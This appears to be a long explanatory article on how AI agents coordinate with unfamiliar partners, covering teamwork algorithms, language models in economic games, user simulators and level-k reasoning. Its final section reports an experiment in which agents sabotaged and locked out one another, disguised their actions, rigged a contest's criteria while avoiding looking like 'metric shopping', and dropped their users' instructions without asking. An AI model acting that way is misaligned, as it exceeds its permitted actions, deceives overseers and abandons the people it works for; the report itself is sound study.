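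If η is 1 and α is 0, this is the same update as before. The second step, called fixed share, matters when a partner changes its strategy. Suppose the agent from the earlier example sees 20 conventional moves in a row. Without fixed share, the odds in favour of a humanlike partner are now about 3.5 billion to one. If a self-play partner then takes over, it will take 12 unconventional moves in a row to reverse those odds. With α = 0.1, neither type's weight can fall below 5%, so two unconventional moves are enough. The drawback is that the agent sometimes mistakes a humanlike partner's ordinary lapses for a change of partner type.

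Fixed share guarantees a limit on the agent's regret, which is its total prediction error minus the error of the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, with a limited number of switches. If switches are rare, the average regret per move shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent with a completely new partner will do no worse than if it treated that partner as the most similar type it knows.

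The guarantee covers errors in predicting the partner, not points in the game, and even the most similar type can be a poor match. In the 60% example, the self-play type fits the partner better than the other type does, but responding to it loses points. According to the longer account, TALENTS can only be expected to cope with partners who resemble those in its training data.

### How well TALENTS works

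The researchers tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders. They compared it with an agent trained directly with a varied population of partners and with GAMMA, which trained with partners generated by a similar neural network. Neither of these agents identifies its partner's type. The table shows average scores with 12 new AI partners trained to prefer different kitchen jobs.

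| Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |
| GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 | 388 |
| Population training | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

TALENTS clearly performed best in two kitchens and practically tied with population training in Ring. Recognising a partner's strategy helps less in Forced Coordination, where each cook has a fixed set of jobs. The researchers also suspect that TALENTS spent too much of its training there with unhelpful partners and learned the task itself less well.

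In another test, a new partner took over halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without fixed share kept responding as if it were still playing with the first partner, and scored lower in the second half.

The researchers then recruited 119 people online. They assigned each person one of three kitchens and had them play a four-minute game with each of the three agents, in random order. They slowed the agents to human speed. People scored higher with TALENTS than with either other agent (p < .05 for each comparison). They also rated it more fluent and trustworthy than the population-trained agent, but the researchers report no such advantage over GAMMA.

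These results rest on fewer than 119 people, because the researchers removed inactive players and those who failed attention checks. The reported statistics imply that about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings remained, and that the choice of agent explained no more than about 6% of the variation between a person's own games. The effect is therefore real but modest. The study didn't test a version of TALENTS with the inference switched off, so it can't separate the benefit of recognising partners from the benefit of better training.

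Giving an agent a record of past games is not enough to make it adapt. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to choose actions from a long history of play, a method that works well for single agents learning new tasks. Two of these networks averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points with new AI partners in familiar Overcooked kitchens, while an agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. The networks' scores stayed flat over 100 games with the same partner. Longer histories, larger networks and information about the partner's actions did not fix this.

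### Several unfamiliar partners at once

A company's delivery robots may have to work with another company's robots, and the mix may change from day to day. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, in which a developer controls some members of a team but not the others. A small game shows that copying a good individual teammate several times may not be enough.

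Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Strangers, the agents the developer doesn't control, choose 1 a third of the time. If the developer controls one agent, the team wins 4/9 of its games whatever that agent does. If the developer controls two agents and gives them the same policy, their best option is also to choose 1 a third of the time, and the team still wins 4/9. But if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. The two agents therefore need to divide the roles between themselves as well as allow for the stranger.

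Wang and colleagues trained agents to summarise their teammates' behaviour in a set of numbers, which each agent learns by predicting what its teammates will see and do. In a chasing game and four StarCraft battles, these agents finished with higher scores than the alternatives in three of the five tasks. Their scores fell when they met teammates from new training runs, but in three tasks they still did significantly better than similar agents that didn't model their teammates. Teams can also gain and lose members during a task. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) describes an agent that keeps a separate summary of each teammate and deletes it when that teammate leaves.

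In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied teams that have to work with other teams. Their method, N-XPlay, trains some players as copies of one agent and fills the other places from a varied pool. The agent practises with its own team and with strangers at the same time, but the method doesn't identify partners.

In some two-player kitchens, N-XPlay beat ordinary self-play when the partner was a stranger. In five-player kitchens, it did so only when at least three of the five players were strangers. With one stranger, the four self-play agents could presumably do most of the work themselves. Self-play also did well in kitchens where players rarely needed one another. The pool supplied strangers one at a time, so N-XPlay never trained with a second team with its own shared conventions, such as another company's robots. The tests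 of both methods involved only AI agents.

### When both partners adapt

Most of these methods treat the partner as something fixed to identify, but the partner may be trying to identify the agent too. Suppose two agents play the left-right game repeatedly, and each chooses the side that the other chose last time. If they start on different sides, they will both switch every round and never match. Either agent would match a partner that stayed on one side every time after the first round.

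Two agents can resolve a mismatch by each switching only half the time. There is then a 50% chance that exactly one of them will switch, so they need two more rounds on average to match. They would match sooner if one always stayed and the other always switched, but two strangers have no way to agree on who does which.

This difficulty also arises outside this game, because an agent changes its own behaviour as it learns about its partner, which makes the partner's model of the agent outdated. Albrecht and colleagues cite proofs that, in some games, players with beliefs about one another cannot both predict correctly and respond optimally to their predictions. An agent's list of possible partner types can include partners that learn, but the agent then needs to know how they learn.

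An agent that knows what kind of partner it has can teach that partner. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which two agents take turns choosing among three levers with different average payoffs, and share what they earn. The first agent knows the average payoffs and can pull any lever. The second can pull only the two worse ones, and always picks whichever has paid more on average so far. The first agent can sometimes increase their total earnings by giving up the best lever for a turn to show its partner which of the other two is better.

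People adapt too, as the 2019 Overcooked study found, so TALENTS and its human partners were probably adjusting to each other. The TALENTS study measured only the results, not how the partners reached them. Jing and colleagues deliberately kept their partners fixed. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an adaptive agent and an adaptive person settle into stable behavior or keep changing in response to each other. In games where interests conflict, always giving the best response to a partner can also leave an agent open to extortion, which a later section covers.

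### Should agents declare what they are?

An agent could need less time to observe its partner if the partner announced what kind of agent it is. In the two-type example, suppose a trustworthy label raises the starting probability that the partner is humanlike from 50% to 90%. Before observing any moves, the agent now expects the conventional move 84% of the time instead of 60%. A label is most useful when agents first meet on a road, where there may be no time to watch. If the label is wrong, three unconventional moves lower the probability that the partner is humanlike to about 3%, but on a road the first of them could already have caused a crash.

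The bigger problem is that a correct label can reveal very little. A partner that knows an agent was trained by self-play still doesn't know which convention the agent learned. Wang and colleagues found that teams trained by the same algorithm had incompatible conventions, as did the two runs of the Diplomacy agent DORA. Similarly, the label "humanlike" doesn't specify which people the agent resembles, such as American or Indian drivers. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) makes the more general point that each type covers a range of individuals.

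More specific declarations would probably help more. A robot could announce that it keeps left, that it can't lift more than ten kilograms, or that it will hold its course and let others go round it. The last of these would stop two agents who meet in a corridor from repeatedly sidestepping the same way. A partner can also check such statements against what the robot does, which is harder with a label like "humanlike". Agents that share a goal have little reason to lie, but agents in a negotiation might. People may also react to the label itself. None of the experiments described here gave agents a label, so they don't show how much one would help in practice.

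## Are language-model agents humanlike partners?

The label "humanlike" can be of little use to a partner trying to predict what a language-model agent will do. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text that people wrote, so it sounds like a person. Later training rewards it for being helpful and correct, but people who are bargaining or sharing a task are often neither. In experiments, many language-model agents start a game much as people do but play the rest of it differently.

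### What later training changes

As the first section described, post-trained models predict people's responses slightly less well than the pretrained models they came from. A loss of variety in the models' answers can't fully explain this. A model that had only become less varied would still pick people's most common answer as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models picked it less often.

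Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open models, each a pretrained model and its post-trained version, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round bargaining, trading and similar games. The pretrained model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But in games played only once, the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71. Within the bargaining game, post-trained models predicted first-round decisions better, by 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round on, when people could react to how the other side had treated them, pretrained models did better, by 82 to 4.

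Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model towards behaviour that people approve of. Developers often train a model to earn high ratings, with a KL penalty for departing from its pretrained version. The best policy then follows the piKL rule from the section on human data, with the pretrained model in place of the clone and the ratings in place of the reward. Suppose a pretrained model gives a cheated player a 60% chance of retaliating and a 40% chance of forgiving, and raters score forgiveness one point higher. With a penalty weight of 0.5, post-training raises the probability of forgiveness to 83%. The penalty still ties the model to human text, but the ratings shift it towards behaviour that people praise more often than they engage in it.

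Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because post-training usually combines several methods. Both also measure how well a model predicts people rather than how it plays.

### How models play

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. The models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to the textbook solution than people. Teo worked mostly from abstracts, which rarely gave the size of the difference, and many of the models are now several generations old.

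Sharing games are the simplest way to compare language-model agents with people. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept, and people give away about 28%. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse, which leaves both with nothing, and people offer about 40%. Teo cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided the money more fairly than people do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Their average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60%. Only one model came within five percentage points of the human average, and none did so in the dictator game.

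Bin Tareaf also had four copies of each model play a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player gets 20 points a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. Each point contributed gives each of the four players 0.4 points, so the group gains 0.6 points and the contributor loses 0.6. People start by contributing about half their points and end at about 15%. Eight of 11 models contributed close to what people do in the first round, but none did in the last, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. People contribute more when they can pay to punish low contributors, but the same option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison.

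In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. According to Teo's review, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in 2023, compared with 37% for people. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment with six models from 2024 and early 2025. They told the models either that the game had a fixed length or that it would continue after each round with a certain probability. The table shows how often players cooperated.

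| Player | One round only | 0% chance of another round | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Average of six models | 16% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

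In the last column, the models' average is almost the same as people's, but GPT-4o was the only individual model close to it. The first two columns describe the same game in different words. People treated the two descriptions alike, but Claude 3.5 went from cooperating 38% of the time to always cooperating, apparently just because the wording mentioned a possible next round.

Bin Tareaf's smaller models behaved no more like people. Across studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in roughly 20–50% of rounds. None of the 12 models had a cooperation rate in that range, and five cooperated every time. Listing the two options in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. A simple learning rule from 1995, which repeats choices that have led to good results, cooperated 42% of the time, which is within the human range.

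Language models have been weak at coordination. Teo cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 and other models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places. Copies of one model can coordinate much better. In another of Bin Tareaf's experiments, 24 copies of a model met in pairs and tried to say the same name from a list of ten. Ten of the 12 models tested settled on a shared name, some immediately, because every copy chose the first name on the list. When each copy saw the list in a different order, agreement took longer, but most models still reached it because their copies tended to favour the same name wherever it appeared. That tendency wouldn't help a model coordinate with a person who didn't share the preference.

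The evidence on auctions is the thinnest. When an item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows its value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and pays too much, which is called the winner's curse. In a study that Teo cites, GPT-4 overbid in this way, as people do. Its other bids were much like those of a cautious human bidder. Teo found no studies comparing models with people in all-pay auctions, where losing bidders also pay.

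### Do models just retrieve the textbook answer?

Teo proposes a single explanation for these differences:

person's choice = textbook solution + δ

model's choice = textbook solution

The textbook solution to a game is usually a Nash equilibrium. People deviate from it systematically, by a term δ, because they can't work everything out and rely on rules of thumb. In the ultimatum game, for example, the textbook responder accepts any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers below about 30% of the total. A language model's training data includes the solutions to famous games, so the model can retrieve them without the limits that produce δ. In an unfamiliar game it has to work out an answer, and Teo expects its deviations there to follow a different pattern from people's.

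This is a hypothesis that Teo published before running any experiments. Since δ is defined as whatever separates people from the textbook, it is bound to exist, and the real question is whether it has a structure that models lack. Teo proposes four tests:

1. **Conditional dependence:** people's δ should vary with features of the situation, such as the stakes or whether they can identify their opponent.
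2. **Distributional asymmetry:** δ should lean in the direction that a known bias predicts, with a skewness above 0.5. Fear of losses, for example, should make it lean one way when people stand to gain and the other way when they stand to lose.
3. **Path dependence:** in repeated games, a person's choice should depend on their previous one, even after allowing for the state of the game. A model's should not.
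4. **Paraphrase-robustness:** people's δ should stay about the same when researchers word the game in five or more ways. A model's imitation of human behaviour should change with the wording.

Some results fit the equation for models. Two of the three reasoning models in the table, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, almost always defected, which is the textbook choice when there is only one round. The third, Claude 3.7, cooperated between 25% and 66% of the time. Models also played differently when the wording changed, although nobody has run the fourth test in full. But the equation can't be right as it stands. A model that cooperates 65% of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is further from the textbook choice than people are, and so is a model that gives away more than people do in the dictator game. Training to be agreeable explains those cases better than retrieval does.

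Bin Tareaf tried Teo's idea of using altered games. In one, a player who refused an ultimatum offer got 40 points, so the best policy was to refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models did this reliably, and it was also the only one trained for reasoning, by copying a larger reasoning model. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a threshold close to people's in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Teo expects models to deviate in unfamiliar games, so these results don't refute the hypothesis, but they do suggest that a model can retrieve a human habit as easily as a textbook solution.

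### Human habits, applied more rigidly

Zheng and colleagues' other experiment, on rock-paper-scissors, is also evidence against a sharp divide between people and models. The result of one round influenced the next move in 63 of 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people. Teo's third test checks whether a player's previous choice, rather than the previous result, influences the next move, but models that retrieved the textbook strategy of choosing at random would show neither effect.

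People reacted to a loss in various ways, but many models mostly switched to the move that their last one would have beaten. A model that played rock and lost to paper, for example, tended to play scissors next. Zheng and colleagues then had people and models play against two simple programs, each following its own rule about 80% of the time.

- The first program usually repeats a winning move. It plays paper again, and the model's scissors win.
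- The second program usually switches after a win to the move it has just beaten. It plays rock, and the model loses again.

The models beat the first program by an average of 4.5 wins and lost to the second by 6.4. People adapted to each opponent and beat both, the first by 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. Each model played each program only three times, so the scores for individual models are rough, but the models as a group hardly adapted.

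### Models built to imitate people

Developers can also train a language model specifically to behave like people. *Centaur* (2024) describes a model trained on more than ten million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. As the first section noted, it also got better at predicting people in new experiments. Binz and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the size of the loss from ordinary post-training.

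Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. That criticism matters to psychologists, but less to a partner who only needs to know what the agent will do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's success has to be judged in light of its training data. This matters more for coordination, because few shared tasks resemble the psychology experiments Centaur was trained on.

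Prompting takes fewer resources than training, but only some kinds of prompts work. Binz and colleagues found that giving models details about each participant, such as age, education and nationality, hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's choices. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, had more success by describing how people reason. They used the 11–20 game, in which each player requests between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 if the request is exactly one less than the other player's. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 should request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. People most often choose 17.

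The researchers wrote instructions for different depths of this level-k reasoning and found the mix that made GPT-4o agents match the human results. They then had 4,500 people each play one of 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320 new games. The agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. Instructions based on personality types or historical figures sometimes fitted one game but failed in others. The test covered only people's initial play, where ordinary models also act most like humans. A mix of agents can match a group's choices without any one agent acting like a particular person.

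### Language models as simulated users

Developers often use language models in place of people in conversations. One model plays the customer so that another can practise or be tested without waiting for real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this practice by having 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the service agent throughout.

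The simulated customers were too easy to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and up to 77.8% with some. On a 100-point scale of overall likeness to people, the best of 31 simulators scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small test, the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study. Some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

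The problem extends beyond customer service. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and that further training closed the gap but prompting could not. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks and found that they missed some real user behaviors and added some that real users don't show.

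In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user each copy learned from. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another had been further trained on messages from real users. Then 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

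People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitation model to the original 58% of the time, and to the role-play-trained assistant 57% of the time. The role-play-trained assistant had improved mainly at talking to its own training partner. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with that partner and 72.9 with the imitation model. The assistant trained with the imitation model scored 88.7 with the role-playing model and 82.5 with the imitation model. The Overcooked agents in the second section had the same problem, because they had also learned to suit a partner that was unlike real people.

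A bigger imitation model produced a significantly better assistant, but a bigger role-playing model did not. In an automated test on real users' requests, the imitation model helped most with creative writing and made no clear difference in maths or coding, where the answer depends less on understanding the user.

But imitation training doesn't always make a good simulator. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to simulate users or act like people, and these resembled customers less than most of the general-purpose models did. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the customer. Suh and colleagues' simulator had to continue an ordinary conversation, while Zhou and colleagues' simulators had to follow detailed instructions about a booking or an order, which is harder for small specialised models.

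### What a partner can assume

An agent can usually rely on a language-model partner to understand words as people do. The agent can also describe a convention to the model in plain English, as researchers did with Hanabi. In a familiar game, the agent can expect many models to make a first move much like a person's.

The first few moves are a poor guide to the rest of the game, though, which is a problem for agents that use them to identify their partners. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, Gemma 2 began by contributing half its points, as people do. An agent that knew only the types "humanlike" and "self-play" would have classified Gemma 2 as humanlike and predicted that its contributions would fall, but by the tenth round Gemma 2 was contributing nearly everything. The agent also should not assume that a language model will refuse an unfair offer, contribute more after a punishment or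 change a losing habit, unless it has seen that model do so.

Treating each model as a separate type of partner would help, but the types would have to be updated as new models come out. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size, cooperated in all of them. The newest models in these game experiments came out in 2025, so little is known about how the strongest models of 2026 would play.

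## How do unlike agents misread one another?

An agent may expect a language model to play like a person because it talks like one. Agents also get each other wrong in more general ways, and four mistakes matter most for coordination:

- An agent assumes that others reason as it does. The soup-game planner that expected its partner to find the best plan is an example.
- It relies on a label, such as "human" or "AI", instead of on behaviour.
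- It takes an unfamiliar convention for incompetence.
- It takes another agent's conflicting instructions for hostility.

### Guessing what others will guess

Economists use a simple game to study what players believe about one another. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The best pick depends on what the others pick, which depends on what they expect everyone else to pick.

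Level-k reasoning treats this as a ladder. A level-0 player picks at random, so a group of them averages about 50. A level-1 player expects that and guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects the others to guess 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. The guess at level *k* is

50 · (2/3)^*k*,

ignoring the player's own effect on the average, which is small in a large group. The guesses approach 0, the Nash equilibrium. According to Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, people most often guess around 33 or 22. Someone who reasons all the way to 0 will therefore usually lose to them. The best level is one above everyone else's, not the highest.

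A level-1 player needs only a model of the other players. A level-2 player expects the others to guess 33 because they expect it to guess at random, so it also needs a model of their model of it. These beliefs are nested, meaning that A's model of B includes a model of B's model of A.

Two agents sharing a task need compatible levels of theory of mind. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two drivers on a narrow road who both swerve to the same side. Mu, Zeng and colleagues tested the problem with language-model agents that repeatedly chose A or B and earned 5 points each whenever they chose differently. In one version, each agent remembered only its partner's last choice, and both started with the same option.

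- A level-0 agent treats its partner's last choice as fixed, so it switches.
- A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays.
- A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches.

When one agent switches and the other stays, the pair succeeds immediately, and such pairs earned the maximum of 75 points over 15 rounds. Two level-1 agents earned nothing because each kept waiting for the other to move. Two level-0 agents also earned nothing because both switched every time. They would succeed if one of them had a model of its partner, but would fail again if both had the same model.

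Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level from past moves. It earned 70–75 points with partners at every fixed level. Two such agents earned 0 together when they always acted on their best estimate, but averaged 68 when they picked an estimate at random, with more accurate estimates more likely to be picked.

Mismatched levels matter less when more combinations of choices succeed. With three options instead of two, and with more randomness in the agents' choices, mismatched pairs averaged 35–66 points. All these agents ran on the same language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well people coordinate with models.

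### Assuming that others reason the same way

Language models tend to reason further than people in the two-thirds game. Teo cites a 2025 study in which they played in a more sophisticated way than the people in the original experiments. If the models expect human opponents to reason as far as they do, they will guess too low.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of game in *Strategizing with AI*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude overestimated how rational their human opponents were, whether those opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart". This looks like projection, but a model trained on many explanations of why the answer is 0 might also guess too low without considering its own reasoning.

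*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models against records of real people playing the game. Before each guess, the models saw the averages from earlier rounds. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of sessions, while Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. Even a good player seldom wins in a large group, so the comparison between models is more informative than the rates. All three newer GPT models did worse than GPT-4.1, as one would expect if better reasoners carried their reasoning further than the human players did. But a win rate can't show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high.

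Models can also underestimate how much people differ from one another. Across nine prediction tasks, the answers of leading general-purpose models varied only 53–70% as much as people's did. The answers of Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, varied 93% as much, but it was worse at predicting what a particular person would do. An agent that models a typical person may get the average right and still misjudge the person it is playing with.

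An agent can know how deeply its opponent reasons and still respond badly. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed four games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move, and changed the familiar ones so that memorised answers would not work. They told four language models how deeply a simulated opponent reasoned. Three of the models chose the right move in 71–93% of trials, depending on the game, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped one level short.

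In a second test, the models had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little randomness, accuracy ranged from 81–91% in one game to under 3% in another. Some errors came against an opponent that did not reason about others at all. The models only had to respond to its usual move, which they generally identified correctly in their written reasoning, but they then reasoned several steps further and chose a move suited to a more sophisticated opponent.

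All four models did better in trials where their written reasoning addressed what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 40% accurate in those trials and 19% accurate in the rest. But only 6% of its trials included such reasoning, and those may have been easier for other reasons.

### Judging by a label

An agent that knows only what kind of opponents it faces may rely on secondhand information about that kind. Kim tested this in the two-thirds game with 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the other players as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for 4,200 trials in all.

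Kim classified 21 of the models as telling human and AI opponents apart. The median guess of these models was 20 against people and 0 against AIs. Twelve of them typically guessed 0 against AIs, and the other nine lowered their guesses by less. The table shows some of the medians.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
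| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim also concludes that the 21 models are self-aware, but this follows only from an unusual definition of self-awareness as adjusting one's strategy to the type of opponent. A model could do that without any representation of itself, by learning from its training text that people guess about 20 and computers calculate the equilibrium.

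The comparison most relevant to self-awareness is between "other AI models" and "AI models like you". In that comparison, the 21 medians fell by only 1.15 points on average, partly because 12 were already at 0. Kim's definition also oddly classifies Gemini 2.0 Flash as not self-aware because its guess rose by half a point when the prompt added "like you", even though it clearly guessed lower against AIs than against people.

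The models had no real opponents and could not win anything, so the experiment shows how a label changes a model's guess but not whether the new guess is better. The new guess could easily be worse, because the label "AI" covers both agents that calculate an equilibrium and agents that imitate people.

Suppose a model learns that its three opponents are AIs and guesses 0. The opponents imitate people, and they guess 33, 33 and 22. The average is 22 and the target is two-thirds of that, 14.7, so the opponent who guessed 22 wins. The model could have won with any guess between 11 and 22. If it had been wrongly told that its opponents were human, it would probably have guessed about 20, which would have won.

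People respond to labels too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player version for money. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude (p = .004). Eleven students (15.3%) guessed 0 against the models, compared with 4.2% against other students. Six of the 11 explained that the models could reason their way to 0, and another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize.

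The students always faced the language models last, so some of the change may reflect practice. Without the one session in which the comparison game against other students came first, the difference in average guesses shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer significant (p = .153).

The students who expected sophisticated opponents were wrong. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the same game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and both guessed 50. But the mistake didn't stop those students from winning. If a student guesses 0 and both models guess 50, the target is 22.2 and the student wins. Any other guess below 50 would also win, so the result would have given a student no reason to doubt the label.

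Labels may matter less in other games. *Not Yet: Humans Outperform LLMs in a Colonel Blotto Tournament* (2026) examines a game in which players divide a limited force among several battlefields. It found little evidence that people changed their strategies when language models joined the pool of opponents, although the best strategy depends on who is in that pool. People may have concentrated on the rules of this more complicated game and paid little attention to their opponents.

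### Taking an unfamiliar convention for incompetence

In Hanabi, for example, a player who responds to a finesse plays a card they have received no direct hint about, which looks reckless to an agent that doesn't know the convention.

The agent can infer from the results of these plays that the player has a system, even if it can't work out what the system is. Suppose it watches five plays and all of them succeed. At the rates from the human games described earlier, a reckless player would succeed 30% of the time and get five in a row only about 0.2% of the time. A player who follows the convention would succeed 94% of the time and get five in a row about 73% of the time.

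This works only if the agent watches the player with a partner who shares the convention. If the agent is the partner, the player may take one of the agent's ordinary hints as a signal and play the wrong card. Each then has equal reason to think the other incompetent. Similarly, the self-play cook that stood waiting for a person to deliver its soup would have looked idle to that person, but it was following a routine that worked with copies of itself.

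An agent that wrongly decides its partner acts at random may also be unable to correct the mistake. It will treat the partner's moves as uninformative and so ignore the evidence that they follow a pattern.

An agent that sorts partners into a few categories is especially likely to make this mistake. Mu and colleagues paired their adaptive agent with a planner and a population-trained agent in Overcooked, and it usually classified both as level 0. The researchers conclude that neither partner reasons about others. They may be right, but the adaptive agent had no category for partners that follow conventions learned in their own training, so it might have classified such partners as level 0 too.

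The Overcooked and Hanabi studies mostly measured scores. They show that clashing conventions lower scores, but not how often players blame the result on a partner's incompetence.

### Taking a conflicting instruction for hostility

Agents can follow the same conventions, recognise each other's skill and still misjudge each other's motives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Its researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents worked on separate machines but had to install their versions on one shared machine, and at first none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

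Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another and protected their own work with increasingly aggressive methods. Some blocked the others' access to the shared machine or disguised what they were doing.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or were never settled. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

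Some runs with Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, ended in a truce only after one agent had won by force and then restored the others' access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, and that they can take forceful action faster.

The agents' first mistake was to treat interference as evidence of hostility. Suppose an agent thinks a stranger is ten times as likely to have conflicting instructions as to be hostile, and the stranger then overwrites its work. Either kind of agent would do that, so the odds should stay at ten to one. Asking the stranger what it had been told to do would be much more informative.

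Once an agent retaliates, its belief that the other agent is hostile starts to come true. The other agent now faces deliberate sabotage and has good reason to defend itself, and the first agent takes that defence as confirmation. To avoid this, an agent has to foresee that its defence will look like an attack, which requires understanding how the other agent sees it. Anthropic suspects that the more successful models considered this more consistently, but the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

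All three agents in a run were the same model, so agents can misread one another without being different in kind. It would have helped if each agent had assumed that the others reasoned as it did. An agent could have asked itself why it would overwrite someone's work, and the obvious answer was that a user had told it to. In the runs that ended well, agents often recognised that the others had conflicting instructions. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

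In several runs with Mythos 5, the three agents settled the dispute by holding a contest to see which of their languages gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without asking those users.

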